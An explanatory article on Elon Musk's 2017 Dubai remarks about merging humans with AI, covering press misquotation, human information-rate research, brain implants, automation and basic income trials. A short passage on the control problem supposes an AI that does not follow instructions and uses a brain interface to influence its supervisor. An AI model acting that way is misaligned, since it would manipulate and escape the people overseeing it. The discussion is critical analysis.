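# Elon Musk at the 2017 World Government Summit on merging humans with AI

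## What Musk said in Dubai and how it was reported

On 13 February 2017 Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave an interview at the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai for government leaders. He said that humans would probably merge more closely with machines, that automation would cause mass unemployment and make a universal basic income necessary, and that governments should watch the development of artificial intelligence (AI) closely. The remark about merging received the most coverage. Within two days headline writers were claiming Musk had said that humans must become cyborgs, part person and part machine, or lose out to AI, although the quotations in the articles were much more tentative.

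Mohammad Al Gergawi, minister of cabinet affairs and the future in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chair of the summit, interviewed Musk. Al Gergawi had launched the summit in 2013, mainly to involve young Emiratis in the work of government, and it became international within a couple of years, according to AGBI (2025), a Gulf business news site. The 2017 summit, the fifth by its own count, ran from 12 to 14 February and drew over 4,000 people from more than 130 countries. *Elon Musk reaffirms UBI prediction at World Government Summit*, published by BIEN, a network of people interested in basic income, takes that figure from the summit's website. According to the organisers' press release, Musk addressed leaders from 139 nations. The crown prince of Dubai and the emirate's deputy ruler attended the interview, according to Dubai Protocol's official notice, *Al Gergawi interviews Elon Musk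 about artificial intelligence* (2017). The event is now called the World Governments Summit, and Musk and Al Gergawi talked there again in 2023, as recorded in the summit's *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023).

Musk was also in Dubai for Tesla, which began taking orders in the UAE that day. Local readers got that news first, in The National's *Elon Musk launches Tesla in the UAE*. AFP's *Tesla takes on Gulf gas guzzlers* (2017) reported that the company would also set up a Gulf headquarters in the city. A day later, on the sidelines of the summit, Musk and the chairman of Dubai's transport authority signed a deal for the authority to buy 200 Teslas for its taxi fleet, according to Fortune's *Get Ready for Tesla Taxis in Dubai* (2017). Musk was therefore also promoting a product that one of his hosts was about to buy when he told the audience that almost all new cars would be capable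 of full autonomy in about ten years.

Musk was on stage for about 45 minutes, according to Lovin Dubai's *6 Things That Elon Musk Said In Dubai Last Week*, and AI took up only part of that time. Diplomatic Courier, a global affairs magazine, printed a summary the following month that covers sustainable transport, electricity demand (which Musk expected to triple), people on Mars within fifty years, reusable rockets, tunnels under cities, driverless cars, jobs and AI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk worries about a future of dangerous robots and unemployable humans* (2017) reported that he also described virtual reality games that players would be unable to tell from reality. He told Al Gergawi that any prediction about the world in 50 years would be wrong, but most of the stories about merging humans with AI left out this caution.

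Musk was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than "narrow" AI, which does one job such as steering a car. AGI means AI that can do intellectual work in general, and Musk described it as much smarter than the smartest human. Such a system raises the control problem, which is how people can keep something smarter than themselves under control. It also raises what Musk called the usefulness problem, the worry that people will have nothing to contribute once machines do everything better.

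To address both, he suggested a closer "merger" of human ("biological") and machine ("digital") intelligence. He thought this had already begun, with phones, computers and online accounts forming a "digital tertiary layer", a third layer of the mind on top of the limbic system (which he called the "animal brain") and the cortex, which does the thinking. He saw the weak point as bandwidth, the rate at which information passes through a channel, measured in bits per second. To raise it, he proposed a "high bandwidth interface to the brain". Such a device, usually called a brain-computer interface, lets the brain and a computer exchange information directly by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it.

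A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Newsweek described it as "an income for the unemployed", which is a different policy.

### The record, from the video outward

The best evidence of what Musk said is the video. Teslarati's *“A Conversation with Elon Musk” at the World Government Summit 2017* carried it, with a note that Musk comes on stage around the 27:30 mark. No one appears to have published a full transcript. A transcript that circulates online as a Musk "Interview 2017" is from the US governors' meeting of July 2017, where he also talked about AI. Anyone who wants the Dubai wording in writing has to piece it together from quotations, some of which come more directly from the talk than others.

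The summit's organisers published two accounts. The World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), a press release of 14 February, begins with the advice to governments, then covers unemployment. It gives the merger two short sentences near the end, introducing it as "one potential path forward". The World Governments Summit's *Elon Musk* (2018), an article by Adam Jezard from April 2018, has longer quotations about AI, aliens and Mars but does not mention merging.

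In the press release, Musk says "We need to be very careful about how we adopt AI". Jezard quotes the same remark as "we need to be just be very careful in ... how we adopt artificial intelligence". Jezard's version sounds like natural speech, while an editor has clearly revised the other. The press release came from the event's organisers and keeps the sense of the remark, but it is a poor guide to Musk's exact words.

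Reporters who worked in the hall or from the video quoted Musk's remark about driverless cars in slightly different words, which gives some idea of how much ordinary note-taking changes a sentence. AFP has "My guess is probably that in 10 years", Jezard has "My guess is in probably 10 years", and Smart Cities World Forums, in what reads like an eyewitness report, has "My guess is that in probably about ten years". All three kept "my guess" and "probably". A different preposition in two reports of the Dubai interview therefore means very little, but a missing "probably" is worth checking.

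Most coverage of Musk's remarks about merging humans with AI repeats the American business channel CNBC, and these stories are the furthest removed from the event. Fortune, the Independent, ITPro and Live Science all credited CNBC for the central quotation, so they count as a single source for it.

### "Probably see" and "must"

In CNBC's version, as Fortune reproduced it, Musk said that over time "I think we will probably see a closer merger" of biological and digital intelligence. He added that a fast interface to the brain would help achieve a symbiosis between the two and "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". ScienceAlert, a science news site, printed a version without the hedges. The main variants compare like this:

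| Source | The merger | The brain's link to the digital self | The control problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, quoting CNBC | "I think we will probably see a closer merger" | "digital version of yourself" | "maybe solves the control problem" |
| World Government Summit press release | "one potential path forward" (the organisers' paraphrase) | "digital extension of yourself" | No quotation |
| Newsweek | "a path to having some sort of merger" | No quotation | A merger could solve it (paraphrase) |
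| ScienceAlert | "we will see a closer merger" | "the bandwidth of the brain" | "solves a control and usefulness problem" |

Newsweek's sentence is probably a separate one from the same answer, since Newsweek placed it just before the remark that people are already cyborgs. It is useful evidence of Musk's tone because Newsweek did not credit CNBC, yet "a path" and "some sort of" are as tentative as "probably" and "maybe". Three of the four sources, all except ScienceAlert, therefore show Musk raising a possibility.

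Although "version" suggests a copy and "extension" a tool, the choice matters little because Musk's point about the speed of the connection comes through either way. Without "probably", his guess reads as a firm prediction. Leaving out "maybe" is more misleading. Musk's most contestable claim about the merger was that a brain interface might help people control an AI smarter than they are, and ScienceAlert presented it as settled.

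The headlines went further than any of the quotations. CNBC wrote in its headline that humans "must merge" with machines or "become irrelevant". eTeknix's *Elon Musk* put "Humans Must Merge with Machines or Become Irrelevant" in quotation marks, as though Musk had said it. The Next Web's headline was *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017), although Musk had said "I think" and "probably". Sulleyman's (2017) article in the Independent was headlined *Elon Musk: Humans must become cyborgs to avoid AI domination*, and ITPro's *Elon Musk* used "must merge with AI to survive". Both articles then quoted Musk's hedged sentence in full.

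The headlines had some basis, since Musk did present the merger as an answer to people becoming useless. But he didn't say it was the only answer, so "merge or become irrelevant" overstates his claim. He also said only that it would "maybe" work, which doesn't support "must". "To survive" has even less support, since the quotations about the merger concern usefulness and control and never mention survival. A week later, The Conversation accurately reported that Musk had "suggested" humanity "might stave off irrelevance" by merging with machines.

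Some of the later confusion comes from Axios' *Elon Musk*, an interview that ran under the headline "Humans must merge with machines". Musk gave that interview later, for the television series "Axios on HBO", and it isn't evidence of what he said in Dubai.

News outlets also misreported other parts of the interview. The worst error was about jobs. SmartCompany, an Australian business site, quoted Musk on the spread of robots as saying "These are things that I wish would happen". The fuller quotation that BIEN took from Fast Company reads "These are not things I wish will happen". Leaving out "not" made Musk appear to hope for mass unemployment. ITPro reported that humans process information at 10 bits per second, but according to Sulleyman, Musk gave that figure for typing on a phone, which is a much narrower claim. Newsweek and SiliconANGLE both reported that Musk told governments to regulate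 AI, but the organisers' accounts quote him as saying that governments should "keep a close eye" on it. Newsweek also dated the interview to Wednesday instead of Monday.

HotHardware's *Elon Musk Wants Humans To Embrace Cybernetic Borg Implants* reports that Musk reassured the audience that nobody need fear an evil dictator AI "because we are the AI collectively". No other report from Dubai includes that line, which probably comes from his 2016 interview with Y Combinator, the start-up investor.

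### "Neural lace" and Neuralink

Many accounts of the Dubai interview have Musk calling for a neural lace, a fine mesh of electrodes in the brain named after a device in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. He had certainly used the term in June 2016, at the Code Conference in California. There he told the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg that people were already cyborgs, limited by how slowly they get information in and out, and that the way forward was to use a neural lace to achieve symbiosis with digital intelligence. Ricker, who covered the session for the technology site The Verge in *Elon Musk*, noted that scientists were already working on something similar. A Harvard group had made a grid of wires, a few millimetres across, that could be injected into the brain to record the activity of neurons.

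None of the reports from Dubai quotes Musk using the phrase "neural lace" there. *Cyborg Future?* (Deamer, 2017), published by Live Science on the day of the talk, reported the merger remarks from CNBC and correctly explained as background that Musk had discussed a "neural lace" at the previous year's Code Conference. Carlon, in a post for a law journal at Syracuse University, relied on Deamer's article alone for the Dubai speech and presented the neural lace as part of it. Teslarati's writer took Musk's remarks about cyborgs as "an obvious hint" at a neural lace, which is a reasonable guess about what he had in mind but not evidence that he used the phrase.

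The "house cats" comparison may have entered the coverage the same way. NEXT Conference's *To keep pace with computers, do we have to become digitally superhuman?* (2017) reproduces a passage from the Guardian's coverage, according to which humans who fail to merge risk becoming "house cats" to artificial intelligence. Ricker reports that Musk made the comparison in June 2016, when he said people would be so far below the machines in intelligence as to be like a pet, "Like a house cat." It is missing from the organisers' accounts of Dubai and from the longer sets of quotations in Newsweek and ScienceAlert. Musk could have repeated it on stage, which the video would settle, but it seems likelier that an old quotation slipped into a new story.

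Musk co-founded Neuralink, his brain-computer interface company, in 2016, as the anthropology magazine SAPIENS notes, but it only became public knowledge in March 2017, a few weeks after the summit. So he already had a company to build a high-bandwidth interface when he told the Dubai audience that one might solve the control problem. No report says he mentioned the company. Some later writers mistakenly say he created Neuralink after the talk, as if the talk had led to it.

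Musk had hinted at Neuralink before he spoke in Dubai. At the Code Conference he had said of the neural lace that if nobody else made one, "I should probably do it", according to BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*. Dezeen, a design magazine, noted in its report on Dubai that he had said on Twitter he was working on it. A listener who followed Musk closely could have guessed his plans, but most of the officials in the hall would have known him for the cars he was selling that week. By April he was discussing the company openly, and he told the website Wait But Why that Neuralink aimed to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years, as Toh (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*.

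## Would merging with machines keep humans relevant?

Musk argues that people already have a digital tertiary layer, but that its link to the brain is slow, especially on the way out, because people mostly type to their devices with their thumbs. In Dubai, he said that computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while a person typing on a phone manages about 10, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*. He argues that a high-bandwidth interface would speed up the link, which would "maybe" solve both the control problem and the usefulness problem.

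Measurements can test the second and third steps. The fourth is harder to test, and Musk barely explained it on stage. He had said more five months earlier in an interview with Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator and his co-founder at the AI lab OpenAI, published as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). Musk said that the cortex and the limbic system work well together, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. He argued that AI, if linked closely enough to a person, would become a third part that works with the other two in the same way. If everyone who wanted such a link could get one, he said, nobody would need to fear an "evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI, collectively".

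But in 2016 Musk mostly worried about other people. He didn't expect AI to turn on humanity by itself "right off the bat", but he feared that a small group would control powerful AI and misuse it, or that a dictator would steal it. Giving everyone access is a reasonable answer to that worry. In Dubai he was worried about AGI itself, and sharing such a system among millions of owners would not by itself make it obey them.

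### Ten bits against a trillion

Musk's figures of a trillion and 10 bits per second imply a gap of a hundred billion to one. Much of that gap comes from counting two different things. The trillion is raw capacity, the number of ones and zeros a machine can move each second, whether or not anyone needs them. Researchers usually measure human typing by the information it carries, or how much each keystroke reduces a reader's uncertainty about the message. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit of information.

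Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use that figure to work out the rate for an expert typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or two a second:

2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

The same calculation converts any typing speed to bits per second by dividing words per minute by 12. The average phone user types 36 words a minute, according to *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* on the technology site Live in the Future, which makes 3 bits per second. Musk's figure of 10 bits per second therefore fits an expert at a full keyboard better than someone typing on a phone. But he may have counted differently. If every letter or space were equally likely, each would carry nearly 5 bits, and the average phone user would reach about 14 bits per second.

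Thumbs are, if anything, slower than Musk said, but that helps his argument only if thumbs are what holds people back. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think the limit is in the brain. They collected measurements of human performance spanning most of a century and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

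Blindfolded speedcubing suggests that slow hands are not the problem. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with very little movement. Competitors spend about as long memorising the cube as solving it, but memorising would take far less time than solving if slow hands were the limit. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards gives about 18 bits per second at world-record pace, and memorising strings of binary digits gives about 5. Professional players of the video game StarCraft, who move their fingers very fast, reach 10.

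The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the brain already has a fast connection to the outside world, but it discards all but about one bit in every hundred million. The slow part seems to be further in, where people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. A faster connection to a computer would still be limited by that slow part. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that we think much faster than we speak. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were there at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of implanted electrodes, because they predict that even with the electrodes he would communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits per second.

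The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Speech carries about 39 if one counts its sounds and about 13 if one counts its words, according to estimates cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). But even the higher figures don't support the argument that a faster interface would keep humans relevant. An interface that let people express themselves at 50 bits per second would be about 17 times faster than typing on a phone, but Musk's computer would still be 20 billion times faster than the person. Talking to a phone is already about four times faster than typing on it.

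Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Those are the tasks that matter for the merger, since few people want an implant to send a computer the signals that control their balance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as contested, but it estimates that the stage of human thinking that handles one thing at a time runs at only tens of bits per second.

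*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more troublesome objection. Every existing measurement was made through a natural body, so no one has ruled out a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that an implant might tap. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, considers the question open but doubts that the stream is orders of magnitude faster. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while the timing of their rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because that timing has to match the muscles'.

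Jiang also points to a limit that Musk did not mention. An implant that reads more of the brain will pick up words that a person is only considering or is holding back. The user has to decide which of these to send, and people decide slowly. Software can save the user some of these choices by guessing ahead, so Jiang expects better implants to bring substantial gains early on and much smaller ones later.

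Matt Angle of Paradromics, an American company that makes brain implants, disputes little of this, although he has a commercial reason to. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts a ceiling of about 50 bits per second and says it seems to upend the idea of brain interfaces as a form of transcendence. He defends high bandwidth on other grounds. An implant has to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a short message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. He adds that reading about the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither shows that an implant would make a healthy person think faster.

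### What implants can do so far

The quickest way to compare implants with ordinary communication is to convert everything at one bit per letter.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Implant decoding attempted speech | 62 | 5 | Zheng and Meister |
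| Average typing on a keyboard | 51 | 4 | The New York Times |
| Average typing on a phone | 36 | 3 | Live in the Future |
| Implant decoding attempted finger movements | 22 | 2 | Live in the Future |
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |

Researchers in the BrainGate2 trial, run from Mass General Brigham and Brown University, published the finger-movement result in March 2026. A man with a spinal cord injury typed on a virtual keyboard by trying to move his fingers, and got only 1.6% of words wrong. Scientific American called this the "speed of texting" in the headline of *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, although he typed at about 60% of the average texting speed. The speech implant is faster than typing with thumbs, but nothing in the table is faster than talking.

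Experiments on animals have reached much higher rates. In *SONIC*, Perkins and colleagues (2025) played rapid sequences of tones to sheep, recorded activity in the auditory cortex with a Paradromics implant, and trained a neural network to identify the tones. They got over 200 bits per second, several times the rate of human speech. But the implant was reading the brain's response to sounds the experimenters had just played, rather than anything the sheep were trying to communicate, and it was reading from a part of the brain that everyone agrees is fast. The result shows that an implant can carry more information than a person has to send, which counts against the view that the connection between brain and machine is the bottleneck.

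Neuralink's own speed is less certain. Paradromics' *Think Fast* puts the sheep figure at 10 to 20 times the rates from the BrainGate and Neuralink trials, which would put those trials at roughly 10 to 20 bits per second. This estimate comes from a competitor and mixes different tests. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary computer mouse in a pointing test, and less than half a bit per second for an interface that needs no surgery.

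Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, had been tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. In *The Merge*, Vance describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant gave him the use of a computer. That was a large gain for him because he started from so little. A healthy person with two hands and a voice has less to gain, since they already start from the top rows of the table.

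By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reported the decision the next day. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that gathers the evidence a company needs to apply for permission to sell its device. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has not approved the implant itself and that Neuralink did not give the trial's size or length. The device is still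 experimental nearly ten years after Musk spoke of having a product in about four years.

All the human trials listed on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with impairments: one for controlling computers and robotic arms, one for restoring speech and a planned one for restoring sight. No healthy volunteer is testing whether an implant helps a person keep up with AI, and the safety evidence helps explain why. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the safety record in October and found that patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete. Tu concludes that doctors should not yet treat any implant design as generally safe. A patient who cannot speak may sensibly accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person who only wants to type faster probably shouldn't.

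Specialists said much the same a month after the Dubai talk, when The Daily Beast asked three of them about it for *Could You Be a Droid Elon Musk's Looking For?* (2017). John Donoghue, the Brown University neuroscientist who developed BrainGate, said that brain interfaces had less bandwidth and reliability than "what nature gave us—hands, voice, and ears". He thought neither the technology nor the understanding of the brain was sufficient for a full high-bandwidth link. The sheep experiment has weakened his claim about the technology, but his claim about understanding the brain still holds. Adam Gazzaley, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, doubted that many people would be willing to have brain surgery for enhancement, or that they should.

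The third, the neurosurgeon turned investor Andrew Firlik, strongly agreed with Musk, saying, "Not only is what Elon saying possible, it's inevitable". But the products his fund backed were things like virtual reality and external electrodes, which mostly reach the brain through the eyes, ears and skin. He was agreeing that technology would change how people think, a much easier claim to defend than Musk's.

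### Would it keep people useful?

If the engineering works, whether people stay useful depends on what they add to the machine. Writing in The Conversation a week after the summit, the roboticist Michael Milford argued that people might at first fill gaps for the machine, for instance by making judgements that depend on context. As the machine improved, the gaps would shrink until there was "less reason to include humans in the loop at all". The brain would be the slow component, while the machine developed, by his estimate, a million times faster. A better connection doesn't prevent people from becoming less useful, and it might even speed up the process, since the machine could learn from their corrections.

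The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued against this route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that implants carry medical risks, and that people can get most of the same benefits by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body. He also argued that sending more data into the brain would do little for thinking unless the rest of the brain could make sense of it faster. Zheng and Meister made a similar point ten years later and quantified it.

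Sam Altman, who interviewed Musk in 2016, has defended merging more recently. He co-founded Merge Labs, which emerged in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. To avoid pushing electrodes into brain tissue, its scientists plan to give neurons proteins that make their activity visible to ultrasound, which can image centimetres into the brain, while current electrodes reach a few millimetres. The company won't say how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing gene therapy would spread widely enough through a human brain. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, says the work "will probably take many years".

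Blania's reason for merging differs from Musk's. He thinks a brain interface is "equally important as AGI itself", because it would help people to be more creative, understand more and find very capable AI meaningful. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* likewise describes a more natural way for anyone to interact with AI. This is a better argument than the one about bandwidth, because an interface might enrich a person's experience even if they still make decisions at 10 bits per second. But people can enjoy or understand what AI does without contributing to it, and the usefulness problem is about contributing. Merging might keep people useful for a while longer in jobs where their judgement still adds something and typing or talking slows them down, but there can't be many such jobs.

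### Would it keep AI under control?

The control claim fails for a different reason, because giving orders takes very little bandwidth, and a command to stop needs only one bit. Faster output would not give people what they lack, which is a way to tell when a system smarter than they are needs stopping and some assurance that it would comply.

Musk has since made the argument more carefully. The fan site muskwiki's *human ai symbiosis* collects remarks in which he compares a slow human to a tree, which an AI can't easily serve because nobody knows what a tree wants. If people could express themselves much faster, he says, "We could better align collective human will with AI". He has a point, since fuller instructions leave less to guess. But the argument assumes that the AI is trying to follow the instructions, and getting it to do so is the hard part of the control problem. An interface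 that writes to the brain as well as reading from it could make things worse by giving a misbehaving system a direct way to influence the person meant to supervise it.

The comparison with the cortex and the limbic system doesn't help much either. Those two share a body and die together, so neither can gain by getting rid of the other, whereas an AI running in a data centre could survive without its user. And for people to be "the AI, collectively", nearly everyone would have to join and nobody could run a powerful standalone AI. Anyone who did would have a system that never had to wait for human decisions and, by the figures Musk gave in Dubai, communicated a hundred billion times faster than a person with a phone.

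## Job loss, basic income and meaning

Musk offered the merger as one answer to the usefulness problem, but he expected ordinary automation to put people out of work much sooner, starting with drivers. He expected almost all new cars to be able to drive themselves within about 10 years. He thought driving might be the largest employer, so 12 to 15 percent of the workforce could end up unemployed over about 20 years. He also predicted that robots would do more and more jobs better than people and that goods would become cheap and plentiful. But governments would have to pay a universal basic income, and people would have more trouble finding meaning than getting money.

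Musk had made part of this forecast three months earlier, in November 2016, when he told CNBC there was "a pretty good chance" of ending up with a UBI (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*). He was more confident in Dubai, where he said "I don't think we're going to have a choice", according to Newsweek, though he did not want any of it to happen.

Some reports greatly overstated Musk's job forecast. CNBC wrote that 12 to 15 percent of the "global workforce" would be unemployed, and Inverse's *Autonomy Will Force Basic Income, But Then What?* also applied the figure to the whole world. But when Newsweek and Inverse quote Musk directly, he says only "the workforce". The world had roughly 3.4 billion workers in 2017, so 12 to 15 percent would be 400 to 500 million people, compared with about 19 to 24 million in the United States alone. Newsweek made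 a smaller mistake by presenting Musk as certain that driving is the largest employer, while CNBC quotes him as saying "I think it might be".

### How many people drive for a living

*The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, a U.S. Department of Commerce paper published six months after the talk, found that 15.5 million Americans, about one worker in nine, had occupations in 2015 that driverless vehicles could affect. Only 3.8 million of them, such as truck, bus and taxi drivers, drove people or goods as their main job. The other 11.7 million drove as part of another job, such as policing, building, repair work or home care.

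Musk's 12 to 15 percent is close to the share of workers whose jobs involve some driving, which is about 11 percent. People who drive for a living make up less than 3 percent. The wider group is the wrong one for forecasting unemployment, because an electrician whose van drives itself still has wiring to do and may even get more of it done. *Stick Shift*, a Center for Global Policy Solutions report on the harm from a rapid switch to driverless vehicles, put the likely loss at just over four million jobs. Musk's figure is therefore four or five times too high for the United States. Driving was probably not the largest employer there either, since shops employed about 4.5 million retail salespeople at the time.

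Even the loss of four million jobs would not leave four million people unemployed 20 years later. American drivers are older than the average worker, so many would retire by then. Others would find different work.

### Driverless cars by late 2026

Musk's 10-year forecast period ends in February 2027, and the forecast will be wrong, because almost everyone who buys a new car still has to drive it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the American market with about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Tesla only began selling its driverless Cybercab in mid-November 2026, to "select customers", for $29,990 plus $299 a month (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). Three weeks earlier, every Cybercab Tesla built was still going into its own robotaxi fleet (Potter, *Tesla Will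 Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*).

The technology itself has done better than that suggests. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, 50 percent more than a year before, and that its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles between July and September. Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times for every 100 rides. Musk was roughly right that cars would be able to drive themselves within a decade, but he badly underestimated how long carmakers and buyers would take to switch.

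Self-driving vehicles have had a tiny effect on jobs so far. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars did the work of three full-time drivers, which is a generous assumption given the miles they drive without passengers, they would replace 12,000 people, or about 0.3 percent of the Americans who drove for a living in 2015. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would replace 1.6 percent on the same assumption. The number of people driving heavy trucks rose from about 1.75 million in May 2017 to just over 2 million in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

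The 20-year forecast has not yet expired. CNBC took Musk to mean the 20 years after the talk, ending in 2037. In Inverse's account, the 20 years start once self-driving cars exist, because replacing the world's vehicles would take about that long. That would put the deadline in the 2040s. Driverless trucks and taxis could spread quickly by then, but for the forecast to come true, far more people would have to lose their jobs than drive for a living.

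### Office work and the argument about new jobs

Musk based his forecast on driving, but AI has so far moved faster into office work, where the first signs of trouble are in hiring. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, reports that data from the AI company Anthropic showed slower hiring of younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no rise in unemployment. Overall US unemployment was 4.3 percent in April 2026, and Axios' *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* (2026) described the economy as still at full employment in September.

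The unemployment rate may not reflect this kind of change for some time. A firm that stops recruiting graduates doesn't lay anyone off, and a graduate who takes a worse job or stays at university doesn't count as unemployed. So the figures rule out mass unemployment in 2026, but they can't show that AI isn't harming people starting their careers.

Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that mass unemployment will come. He argues that as machines take over some tasks, people will move to others and new industries will appear. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that it is most productive to give each worker the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose an AI system is ten times as productive as a person at legal research but only twice as productive at advising clients. If computing power is scarce, a law firm does best to use the AI for research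 and have the person advise clients, even though the AI is better at both.

In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the philosopher and basic income advocate Widerquist points out that American unemployment is no higher than it was in the 1960s, despite half a century of enormous automation. He thinks automation has mainly damaged wages and job security, and that this is reason enough for a basic income now.

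Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best reply in January 2026, when he wrote that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*). Earlier machines each did a few things, so workers could move to tasks that no machine could do. A general substitute could learn those tasks too. Comparative advantage would still leave people with something to do, but it sets no lower limit on their pay. If an AI that is twice as good with clients as a person costs $1 an hour to run, and there is plenty of computing power, the person's work is worth about 50 cents an hour.

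This reply works only if AI becomes both general and cheap, and AI for physical work is not yet either. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects full automation eventually, but she told Rogelberg (2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*) that she doubts Musk's timing because robots remain expensive and specialised. Musk's general worry about jobs is therefore much easier to defend than his numbers.

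### What the cash trials tested

Elizabeth Rhodes also spoke at the 2017 summit, on a panel that discussed automation, according to BIEN. She was then running a small basic income pilot in Oakland for Y Combinator. She later directed a much larger trial at OpenResearch, a research organisation that Sam Altman helped fund. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the trial's effects on people's working lives in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), and revised their figures in September 2025.

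The trial randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others, the control group, to receive $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40 percent.

People who got the larger payments were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the control group to be working or looking for work, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their own income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back by about as much, so for every dollar paid out, household income from other sources fell by 29 cents. Most of the freed time went on leisure. Recipients did not find better jobs, and the study was precise enough to rule out even small improvements.

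Younger people accounted for much of the change. Recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, while the study found no significant effect on those over 30, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. OpenResearch treats this split as exploratory.

In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland's national social insurance agency, Kela, paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, chosen at random. The payment was about the same as their basic unemployment benefit, but they kept it if they found a job and did not have to show that they were looking for one. Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the control group. Tighter rules that the government introduced in 2018 for people on ordinary benefits may account for some of this difference. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life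 at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, but fewer than a third of recipients and an even smaller share of the control group responded.

The two trials had different effects on work because they changed different things. The American payments made people richer whether they worked or not, so some chose to work less. The Finnish payments made working more worthwhile because people no longer lost their benefit when they took a job. Both results suggest that a modest basic income wouldn't make most people stop working.

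The trials are decent evidence on whether cash makes people less willing to work, but neither tests the situation Musk described, in which the jobs have already gone. The recipients lived in ordinary economies where they could look for work, and most of the Americans combined the payments with wages. Under mass unemployment, a basic income would have to replace a wage for years, with no job to return to. It would also go to everyone, which could change prices, rents and wages in ways that a trial with one or two thousand recipients can't detect. Someone would also have to pay for it, whereas outside money funded the trials.

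### Would people miss the work or only the wage?

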